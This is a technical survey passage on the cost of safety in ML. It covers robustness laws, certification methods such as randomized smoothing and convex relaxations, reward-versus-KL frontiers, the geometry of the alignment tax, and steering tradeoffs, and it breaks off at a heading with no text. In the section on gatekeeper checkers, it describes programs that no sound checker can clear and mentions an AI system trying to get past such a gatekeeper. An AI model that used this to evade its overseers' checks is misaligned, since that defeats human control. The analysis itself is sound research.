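Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p parameters and n training examples, each with d features and a noisy label. They measured the model's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input changes. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise would allow an honest predictor to, its sensitivity is at least of order

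√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but keeping the sensitivity constant takes about nd. With 10,000 features, a model must have either about 100 times the sensitivity or 10,000 times as many parameters.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions which implies that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. The probability that a fixed function with sensitivity L fits n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so p must be at least of order nd/L² for one of them to fit. Bubeck and Sellke constructed functions that nearly achieve this bound.

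Robustness here requires more computation but not a loss of accuracy, and only for models that memorize noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer might avoid the extra computation by stopping training earlier. Their estimate that robust ImageNet classifiers would need 10 to 100 billion parameters depends on a guess about how many dimensions natural images really have, and they call the estimate highly speculative.

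The theorem concerns the sensitivity of a model's numerical output, which does not necessarily show how far an input is from the decision boundary. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) extended it to the average distance from the boundary and again found that about nd parameters are necessary. Bubeck and Sellke's proof assumes that the weights are not enormous, and they showed that without this assumption the bound can fail for three-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case, which they had left open.

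Even with enough data and a large enough model, finding a robust classifier can take too long. Chen and colleagues describe a construction by Bubeck and others in which a statistical-query algorithm can learn an accurate classifier with a number of queries polynomial in d, but needs exponentially many to learn a robust one. Like the proofs in robust statistics, this one covers only statistical-query algorithms. It also uses a specially designed distribution, so it does not show that robust image classifiers are this hard to find.

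### What the best image classifiers achieve

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with a standard set of attacks and ranks them by robust accuracy, using the lower figure if a stronger attack is known. In an older copy of its CIFAR-10 table, reproduced in *Initial Query*, the top model is from 2023 and has 93.3% standard accuracy and 71.1% robust accuracy. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues reported that the best published robust accuracy was 47%, for a model with about 87% standard accuracy. But classifiers that do not have to be robust still do better on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures this difference, uses a non-robust reference model with 99.4% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10.

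The gap is wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. RobustBench's leading model has 75.2% standard and 42.7% robust accuracy, while the non-robust reference model in *VanillaBench* has 92.1% standard accuracy. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, *VanillaBench* lists a robust model with 78.8% standard and 62.1% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* also compares robust and ordinary models with the same or similar architectures, and finds that the robust ones have substantially lower standard accuracy.

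These robust accuracies were measured against known attacks and are not certified, so a stronger attack can lower them. On CIFAR-100, a model that used the same method as the ImageNet model scored 44.8% under the standard attacks but 42.3% under a stronger one.

Larger models and more data have raised standard and robust accuracy together. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists an 18-layer network with 54.1% standard and 25.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The top model on RobustBench, which is much larger and also trained on 50 million synthetic images, scores about 21 points higher on standard accuracy and 17 points higher on robust accuracy. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier experiments found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 keeps rising with scale but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people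 misread it too. Such images limit robust accuracy but need not reduce standard accuracy, since a classifier can be right about the original and wrong only about the altered version.

Later classifiers improved on those of 2018 in both accuracies at once, which would have been impossible if the 2018 classifiers had been on a frontier like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' construction. Most of the loss measured in 2018 therefore came from limited data, small models and imperfect training, as Schmidt, Raghunathan and Yang and their colleagues had argued. The remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is about six percentage points, and no theorem shows that any of it is unavoidable for natural images.

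The theorems about unavoidable loss fit other kinds of data better. In a screening test for a rare disease, the readings of healthy and ill patients often overlap. If the readings are roughly normally distributed, Dobriban and colleagues' result applies almost directly. A classifier with the best possible protection against small changes to the readings would miss more of the ill patients even when the readings were unaltered, and collecting more data would not prevent this.

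## What does it cost to prove that a system is safe?

A stronger attack could lower the robust accuracies on RobustBench, but it could not invalidate a certificate, which is a proof, produced by a checking procedure, that a system meets its safety condition. However, a checker may fail to certify a safe system, and a developer who deploys only certified systems then cannot deploy it.

Someone who calls safety impossible may mean that no safe system exists, that one exists but nobody can find it, or that one exists but a particular checker cannot certify it. Suppose the best system scores 10, the best safe system scores 9, and the best system that the checker can certify as safe scores 6. Requiring safety lowers the score by 1 point, and requiring certification by this checker lowers it by another 3. A better checker, or a safe system designed to be easier to check, could recover those 3 points,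 but the 1-point loss from requiring safety would remain.

### Certifying a classifier by adding noise

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without examining its internals. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the base classifier gives the top label with probability p, no change to the image smaller than

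σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 100 pixels by a tenth each.

Changing the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The checker can use only p, so its guarantee must hold even for the base classifier whose top label would lose the most copies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. A share p of the original cloud lies on the top-label side, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. After the move, the share on that side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)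 − r/σ), which is above one half if r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

No formula that uses only p can guarantee a larger radius, because some base classifier has this flat boundary. But the actual classifier may be much more robust. If it gives every image the same label, no attack can succeed, yet testing 100,000 noisy copies shows with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Proving a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies, so at that speed the larger proof would take about seven hours.

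On ImageNet, accuracy fell as the guarantee grew. An ordinary network of the same design labels about 76% of the pictures correctly.

| Size of change covered | Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

More noise hides more detail, which lowers standard accuracy. But a large part of the shortfall came from the base classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying each copy, and certified 71% of ImageNet pictures against changes of size 0.5, up from 49% in 2019.

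### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing is much weaker against an attacker who can shift every pixel value by up to ε. In an image with d pixel values, these shifts can add up to a Euclidean distance of ε√d, so the certificate covers shifts of only σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d per value. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that is about 5.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and less than 0.8/255 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values.

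Other kinds of noise don't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each pixel from any symmetric distribution, and a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all pixel values. Most of the noise cancels in the sum, so it changes the sum by only about σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every pixel changes the sum by εd, which matches the noise once ε reaches about σ/√d. With two classes and p = 0.99, the paper's upper bound on the certifiable radius is only about three times the radius that normal noise gives.

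The designer could add more noise instead. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that protects every base classifier against shifts of ε must have a typical size of order ε√d in 99% of pixels. To cover shifts of 8/255 in an ImageNet picture at p = 0.99, normal noise would need a standard deviation about five times the range from black to white.

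In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved the most general limit, which applies even if the noise depends on the image. They require that smoothing leave any two images distinguishable if at least one pixel differs by a full unit. The certified shift is then at most of order 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. Roughly, the squared effects of changing separate pixels add up, so shifting all d pixels has about √d times the effect of shifting one.

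This requirement is strict because it covers pairs of images that differ in a single pixel. Photographs of cats and dogs differ in thousands of pixels, so a classifier usually doesn't need to distinguish two images that differ in one. Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If a picture's width and height double, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double. Since √d doubles too, the certified shift stays the same. The theorems therefore don't show that certifying natural images must become harder as resolution increases.

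They also apply only to certificates based on label probabilities under a single noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second measurement of how often the base classifier is right when the noise stays within a ball around the image. If the classifier makes no mistakes inside a ball that contains a fixed share of ordinary normal noise, then for a suitable type of noise and large enough d, the certified radius is at least 0.02σ√d. The √d cancels the earlier shrinkage, so with σ = 0.5 the certificate covers shifts of about 2.5/255 in every pixel, however large the image is. Li and colleagues found signs that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may meet this condition for a significant share of images.

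### Checking the network itself

Other checkers work through a network layer by layer. Many networks are built from units that compute ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take the small network

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

where x lies between −1 and 1. Its output always lies between 0 and 0.5. If outputs above 0.6 are unsafe, the network is safe, but a checker still has to prove it.

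The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each unit and combines the ranges. Each of the two units lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. This range is too wide because the method ignores that both units receive the same x. It allows the first unit to be 1 while the second is 0, which never happens.

A convex relaxation keeps track of x but replaces each ReLU curve with the triangle that encloses it. The upper edge of the triangle for ReLU(x) is the line (x + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x + 1)/2 − max(0, 2x − 1), which peaks at 0.75 when x = 0.5. This bound is better but still above 0.6.

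Relaxing the two units jointly gives exactly 0.5, and so does splitting the range at x = 0 and checking each half. The developer could also rewrite the network as

ReLU(½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½)),

which gives the same output for every x in the range. Interval arithmetic then gives the exact answer.

| Network and checker | Proved range of output |
|---|---|
| Original network, intervals | −1 to 1 |
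| Original network, each unit relaxed separately | −0.5 to 0.75 |
| Original network, both units relaxed jointly | 0 to 0.5 |
| Rewritten network, intervals | 0 to 0.5 |

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of fast checkers can do no better than the best relaxation that treats units separately. Computing this relaxation for networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 took more than 22 CPU-years, and the results were only slightly better than those of an existing method. The smallest harmful change an attack found was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the checker could rule out.

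This barrier applies only to that family. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter relaxation of individual units, and its fast algorithm outperformed the best possible checker subject to the barrier. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proved that relaxing any fixed number of units and layers jointly still fails on some networks. But it also showed that adding a polynomial number of well-chosen units to a network can make such a relaxation exact.

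### Can a network be both accurate and easy to certify?

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives a case where rewriting the network cannot help. The network must give a negative output near −2 and 2 and a positive output near 0, and interval arithmetic must certify each of these three points at every radius below 1. The output must then be 0 at −1 and 1, where the regions meet. The paper proves that if a ReLU network has the same output at both ends of a range, interval arithmetic also includes that output for some range strictly inside it. Here it includes 0 for some range strictly between −1 and 1, so it cannot certify the middle point at every radius below 1. Yet a network with one hidden layer can classify all three regions correctly.

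This impossibility arises only when a single network must work for every radius up to the midpoint, so a developer can avoid it by giving up 1% of the radius. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) had already proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any δ above 0, some ReLU network stays within δ of the function, and interval arithmetic on that network computes the function's range on every box to within δ. If the function is 1 within 0.99 of the middle point and −1 within 0.99 of the outer points, and δ is 0.5, interval arithmetic can certify all three points at radius 0.99.

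Certification can also require depth. Mirman and colleagues proved that interval analysis cannot certify any network with one hidden layer at radius 0.5 on nine points that are 2 apart and have alternating labels. It can certify some deeper networks on the same points, by the 2019 theorem.

So for any accurate and robust network, there is another that is almost as accurate, and interval arithmetic can certify its robustness up to an arbitrarily small margin. Certification therefore does not have to lower accuracy, but the theorem gives no method for training such a network, and the network may have to be very large.

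In practice, certified networks have been much less accurate than ordinary ones. Baader and colleagues report that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for shifts of 8/255 was 32% in 2018, from a network with 49% standard accuracy, while ordinary classifiers exceeded 95%. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma et al., 2024) reports only about 35% certified and 53% standard accuracy. Networks without certificates resist known attacks of this size on about 71% of images, so much of the gap probably comes from the checkers and from training networks to suit them.

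An exact checker would certify every robust network, but it may have to consider every combination of ReLUs being on or off, and a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Salman and colleagues note that the exact checker Reluplex can take several hours on a network of this size with only five inputs. The problem is NP-complete, so no exact checker is fast on every network unless P = NP. But exact checking is fast on medium-sized networks trained with a relaxation-based method, and much slower on those trained in the ordinary way.

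### Programs that no checker can clear

A neural network of this kind finishes after a fixed number of steps, but a program may run forever. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper can read the code and must block any program that would ever perform a forbidden operation. It approves a program only if it finds a certificate that a checker can verify in finite time. The checker is sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe program.

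A program can search through all possible certificates for one that certifies the program itself, and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the checker would have certified an unsafe program, which contradicts soundness. So no certificate exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe but never approved. Such a program needs little code beyond the checker itself. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, Pérez-Acle built such programs by adding fewer than 950 characters.

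Every sound checker must therefore reject some safe programs, but this doesn't prove that performance suffers. The rejected program does nothing useful, so a shorter program that does nothing could replace it. More generally, a developer can wrap any program in a monitor that blocks the forbidden operation just before it happens. The wrapped program is safe by construction, and if the original was safe, the two do the same thing, apart from the time the monitor takes.

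A rule that the program must always answer eventually is different, because no monitor can enforce it without changing what some programs compute. One can list all the programs that a sound checker certifies under this rule, and then write a new program that, given the number n, runs the nth program on n and adds 1 to its answer. The new program always answers, because every program on the list does. But it differs from the nth program on input n, so no certified program computes the same function. Requiring certificates therefore rules out a function that a safe program can compute, though the example is artificial.

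A time limit makes these questions decidable. If the rule covers only the first T steps, the gatekeeper can check it by running the program for T steps in a sandbox. But no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. But an AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper would not choose its programs at random.

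### Does *The Alignment Trap* prove more?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims much more broadly that safe AI systems are almost impossible to find, and that checking whether a system is safe is intractable even if some errors are acceptable.

In the argument about checking, Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for it. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Checking this is coNP-complete, so no method is fast for every formula unless P = NP. This part is correct, but a system that fails on one of the 2ᵐ inputs has an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ.

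A tolerance of one in a billion falls outside this range once inputs have 30 bits, because 2⁻ᵐ is then below one in a billion. Yao argues instead that it falls within the range for any sufficiently complex system. If a developer tests 4.6 billion random inputs and none fails, they can conclude with 99% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. The number of tests does not depend on m. Random testing would not protect against an attacker who searches for the rare failures, so exact checking still matters in that case.

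Yao argues that safe systems are almost impossible to find because robustly safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. The proof contains an error. Yao assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights, so if a network's margin is above the required minimum, all networks with close enough weights are safe too. Together they form a region with nonzero measure. For example, if a system outputs wx for inputs x between 0 and 1, and outputs above 1 are unsafe, every w up to 1 is safe. Yao's own experiment also found safe systems by chance, with 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies having a hazard probability below 1%.

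The paper's other theorem, that training almost never reaches a safe system, assumes as an axiom that the set of safe systems is extremely thin. So the paper proves that checking arbitrary systems exactly is hard, but not that safe systems are rare or that a developer cannot build a safe system that is easy to check.

### Writing the program together with its proof

Developers can avoid having to check arbitrary programs by using proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof of its safety. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. The recipient rejects programs without a proof, but this does no harm if the developer can write an equally good program that has one.

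The main burden is then the work of writing proofs, a development tax in Leike's terms. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating system kernel. AI is now reducing this work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found, which improved the software and made it easier to certify.

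A proof covers only precisely stated properties, no matter who writes it. Developers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer from a language model.

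## Do any theorems show that safety training must make a language model less capable?

Because nobody can define a harmful answer exactly, developers usually train language models using a reward model, which scores each answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training on the score alone could destroy much of what the language model had learned, so developers also penalize the language model for moving away from the base model, the version before this training. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the base model, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the new model's answers. It is 0 when the two models are identical.

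Training then tries to maximize

expected reward − λ × KL(new, base),

where a larger λ keeps the new model closer to the base model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out exactly how much reward a model can gain at a given KL divergence.

### The most reward for a given distance

The best model under this objective multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add to 1. Suppose the base model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, and λ is 1. The good answer's probability is multiplied by 2.718 and the bad one's by 1, so after rescaling the good answer has a probability of 2.718/3.718, or 0.731. The expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.731, a gain of 0.231.

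Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the gain always equals

λ × (KL(new, base) + KL(base, new)).

The order matters because the first divergence averages over the new model's answers and the second over the base model's. In the example they are 0.111 and 0.120, which add up to 0.231. The proof of the formula uses the fact that each answer's reward equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The new model's average reward is therefore λ × KL(new, base) plus the constant, and the base model's is −λ × KL(base, new) plus the constant. Subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant and gives the formula.

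No other model at the same distance from the base model can have a higher average reward, because it would then score higher on the training objective than the model that maximizes it. Changing λ gives the rest of the Pareto frontier. In the example, the good answer's probability is 0.881 at λ = 0.5 and approaches 1 as λ approaches zero, while KL(new, base) approaches 0.693.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their formula disproves an older rule that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. But the two agree for small changes, because the gain is then about √(2 × V × KL), where V is the variance of the reward under the base model. In the example, this approximation is within 2% of the true gain. Small improvements in safety therefore require very little divergence from the base model, since halving the gain cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter.

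Developers can estimate the frontier before any training, using only the base model's answers and their rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for safety training on a 7-billion-parameter model and for a summarization task on a smaller one. Best-of-N, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score, came close to the frontier at every distance. Two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, produced much lower rewards at the same distance. That shortfall is due to the methods themselves, though best-of-N avoids it only by generating N answers to every question.

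### Why distance is only a proxy

The frontier relates reward to distance, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe as a proxy for how much general capability the model keeps. In the two-answer example, the good answer could be a refusal to help with a crime or the correct solution to a maths problem. In the second case, the model becomes more capable, even though the KL divergence is still 0.111.

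A small KL divergence limits how much capability a model can lose. By Pinsker's inequality, a score between 0 and 1 cannot fall by more than √(KL/2) on the prompts where the divergence is measured. A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a loss of at most 0.1. Because this is an upper bound on the loss, it doesn't show that safety training must make a model less capable.

The formula for the best model implies no loss on unrelated tasks. If the safety reward is the same for every answer to a maths question, e^(r/λ) is also the same for every answer, and the rescaling cancels it. The best model then answers maths questions exactly as before, however much its answers to harmful requests change. A real network uses the same parameters for both kinds of question, so training it on harmful requests can also change its maths answers, but the theorem sets no minimum for this effect.

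Errors in the reward model can also make training counterproductive. Suppose the base model gives three answers with equal probability, and only the first is good. The reward model scores the first answer 1 and the second 0, but mistakenly scores the third 2. At λ = 1, the best model under these scores gives the good answer 24% of the time, down from 33% before training. At λ = 0.5, it does so only 12% of the time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that averaging the scores of n reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√n, provided that their errors cancel out on average. This loss comes from measuring safety inaccurately, so it isn't caused by the safety guarantee itself.

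### The angle between safety and capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, looks for capability lost to safety training in the model's internal representations. At each layer, a language model turns its input into a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer and that moving it in another makes the model better at some task. Both directions have length 1, and α is the angle between them. Safety training moves the point at most a distance B, which represents the limit that the KL penalty puts on training.

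Let S be the safety gain, the length of the shift as measured along the safety direction, and let C be the change in capability, measured the same way along the capability direction. A shift that changes capability by C has at most √(B² − C²) of its length left at right angles to the capability direction. A unit of movement along the capability direction adds cos α to safety, and a unit at right angles to it adds at most sin α. The largest possible safety gain is therefore

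S = C cos α + sin α × √(B² − C²).

Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. With one capability, τ is cos²α. If capability must not change (C = 0), the largest safety gain is B√(1 − τ). With B = 1 and τ = 0.19, this is 0.9, so keeping capability fixed reduces the largest possible safety gain by a tenth.

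Small overlaps with many capabilities add up. If the safety direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 19 capabilities that are at right angles to one another, each contributes 0.01 to τ, which is again 0.19.

Young also predicts how τ changes as models get larger. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of unrelated features have to overlap. If m unrelated capabilities point in random directions in a model with d dimensions, they add about m/d to τ. Other overlaps remain at any size because the tasks are related. If these lasting overlaps contribute 0.09 and there are 400 unrelated capabilities, τ is about 0.19 with 4,000 dimensions and 0.10 with 40,000, and it approaches 0.09 as the model grows. But m/d doesn't shrink if the number of unrelated capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

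Young expects lasting overlaps for persuasive writing and chemistry, where the same knowledge can serve harmless and harmful requests, but not for arithmetic or translation. These predictions are untested. The theorem assumes lasting overlaps and does not prove that any particular capability has one.

### A tax rate without a sign

When the angle between the safety and capability directions is zero, the formula becomes S = C, so every unit of safety adds a unit of capability. But Young calls the trade-off in this case "linear and unavoidable", and says that any safety gain requires a loss of capability when the tax rate τ is 1. That is true at 180 degrees, where the two directions are opposite. The tax rate is 1 in both cases because squaring removes the sign.

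| Angle | τ | Safety gain if capability stays fixed | Change in capability at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 64° | 0.19 | 0.9 | +0.44 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 116° | 0.19 | 0.9 | −0.44 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The table uses B = 1. At 64 degrees, a developer who wants to avoid losing capability gives up nothing, because the shift that adds the most safety also improves capability. Young recognizes this possibility in a corollary about a "negative tax", but the tax rate alone doesn't show whether capability rises or falls. *SAVeR²* (2026) makes this distinction by comparing a model's reasoning performance before and after safety training, and counts a tax only if performance falls.

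Even at 116 degrees, a model can gain safety without losing capability, though the formula limits how much it can gain within a given budget. A developer who wants a safety gain of 1 with no change in capability can increase B from 1 to 1.11. This takes about 23% more KL divergence, which grows with the square of the distance for small shifts. The developer chose the budget and could raise it if the model's capabilities remained intact. In this mathematical model, a loss in a single capability is unavoidable only at 180 degrees. With several capabilities, a loss is unavoidable only if the safety direction is the exact reverse of some positively weighted sum of the capability directions.

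The budget cannot grow without limit, however, because the analysis holds only near the base model, and larger shifts can change the directions themselves. Young also scales every capability direction to length 1, which discards information about how quickly performance changes along it. A shift of −0.44 could lower one test score by four points and another, at the same angle, by a few hundredths of a point. If the base model is already at its best on a task, a small shift in any direction has almost no effect, and the loss from a larger shift depends on how sharply performance curves downward.

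The most restrictive assumption is that training shifts the representation in the same way for every input. Even if safety and capability point in opposite directions, so that τ is 1, a model that shifts its representation only for harmful requests can become safer without getting worse at maths. Young acknowledges that real shifts depend on the input and analyses their average. But safety tests and maths tests use different inputs, so an average over all inputs can show a conflict that the model could avoid.

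It is also uncertain whether safety is a single direction. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that researchers have located components linked to refusal in particular model families, but this doesn't show that safety as a whole is separable from other abilities.

Some training methods are designed to change the model only in directions that leave capability unchanged. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with general abilities. The paper proves that the rest of the update improves safety while preserving the model's core capabilities. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a similar constraint, with the model's error on reference data as a stand-in for capability. This constraint is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small steps.

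### Steering a model while it runs

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without training it. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the model's internal representations each time it runs. To get a vector for harmlessness, for example, they compare the representations of harmless and harmful answers and find a direction that separates them. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) analyses how safety and helpfulness change with the strength of the vector.

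Their first theorem assumes that steering moves the model's final representation in a direction that separates good answers from bad ones by some margin. The logarithm of the odds of a good answer then rises at least in proportion to the steering strength. Suppose a model gives a good answer 25% of the time, and each unit of strength adds 2 to this logarithm, which is within the range that fits their experiments. The share of good answers is at least 29% at a strength of 0.1, 33% at 0.2, 71% at 1 and 95% at 2. Safety grows roughly linearly at small strengths.

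The second theorem concerns questions unrelated to the behaviour that the developer wants to change. Wolf and colleagues assume that steering adds random noise to the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible answer. Take a question with one correct answer, at 80%, and two wrong ones at 10% each. If steering raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, their weights go from 0.1 each to 0.165 and 0.061. The increase is larger than the decrease, so the correct answer's probability falls to 78.0%. Doubling the score changes to 1 lowers it to 72.2%, which roughly quadruples the loss, from 2.0 to 7.8 percentage points.

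The theorem gives an upper bound on helpfulness, which the paper defines as the probability of the correct answer. At small steering strengths, the bound falls with the square of the strength. But it starts above the model's true helpfulness, so it does not prove any loss from weak steering. With typical values from the paper, a model that answers correctly 80% of the time has a bound of 90% before any steering, and the bound doesn't drop below 80% until the strength passes about 3.1. At a strength of 2, where at least 95% of answers were good in the earlier example, the theorem is consistent with no loss. At a strength of 10, it proves a large loss, from 80% to at most 40%. If about ten possible next words account for most of the probability, the theorem guarantees only an 80% probability that the bound holds.

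Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They steered the base version towards harmless and non-racist answers, and a safety-trained version towards harmful and racist ones. A steering strength of 2.5 reversed the model's usual behaviour in every case, before its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as international law and medical genetics had fallen much. Accuracy on these questions and performance on programming problems were both highest with little or no steering, and fell along a roughly parabolic curve as the strength increased.

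The experiments support the general shape of the curves better than the exact numbers. Wolf and colleagues fitted the theory's parameters to the measured results. When they instead estimated the parameters from the model's internal representations, they generally got smaller values for both safety and helpfulness.

The quadratic loss depends on the assumption that steering acts as random noise on other tasks. A steering vector that happened to favour correct answers could improve performance on those tasks at first. Wolf and colleagues note that ordinary training doesn't necessarily add such noise, which gives it an advantage in preserving helpfulness. The loss therefore comes from the steering method. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate a steered model only at the words that matter for safety. With 100 harmful examples, this produced strong results on safety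 tests and only a minimal loss of general capability.

### How much communication does agreement take?

A single reward score leaves open whose preferences it should reflect. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much N agents, some human and some AI, must communicate to agree on M objectives. Each objective gives every possible situation a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and beliefs. They agree on an objective once any two of them have estimates of its expected value that differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi's lower bound on the communication this requires is of order

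M × N² × log(1/ε) bits,

however intelligent the agents are.

The proof builds on a result for two agents in Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*. Suppose Alice and Bob each know a random number between 0 and 1, and their estimates of the average of the two numbers must be within 0.01 of each other. For any given message from Alice and any value of Bob's number, the estimates are this close only if Alice's number falls in a window that covers 4% of the range. To agree with 95% probability, Alice therefore needs at least 24 possible messages, which takes 5 bits. Bob also needs at least 5 bits, for the same reason. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 raises the minimum to 8 bits each.

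*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a version for N agents in which the objective depends on the sum of N private numbers. The proof applies the two-agent bound to every pair and adds up the results. With 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs, so at 5 bits per pair the total is about 2.5 million bits. However, one message can serve many pairs. One agent could collect everyone's number, rounded to 16 binary digits, and send back the total. All 1,000 agents would then agree to within 0.01 after exchanging about 42,000 bits. The proof therefore does not establish the factor N², but it does show that every agent has to send a few bits, so communication must grow at least in proportion to N.

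The factor M depends on the objectives having nothing in common. In the proof, each agent has a separate private number for each objective. If 1,000 objectives were all known combinations of the same five facts, the agents would only have to share those five facts. But if each of a billion situations needed its own unrelated objective, the agents would have to share a billion bits even at one bit per objective. Nayebi concludes that developers should agree on a small set of objectives and exploit any structure in the task.

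For a narrower class of communication methods, Nayebi proves a stronger bound that also grows with the number of possible situations. Thirty yes-or-no features produce about a billion situations. But if the features are independent, 30 probabilities describe all the situations, and Nayebi gives this as an example of structure that can greatly reduce the communication needed for agreement. Another result shows that if two agents disagree only about a one-in-a-billion event and learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling, they need on the order of a billion samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi recommends testing the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering everything equally.

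All these bounds measure communication or computing time. In Leike's terms, they describe a development tax, and the finished model does not have to be less capable. Agreement also does not guarantee good performance. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs a game in which all the players agree from the start that the same action is best. They still agree no matter how long they exchange estimates, but the action earns them little, even though they could have earned almost the maximum by sharing the right information.

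## Can an assistant help honest users without also helping attackers?

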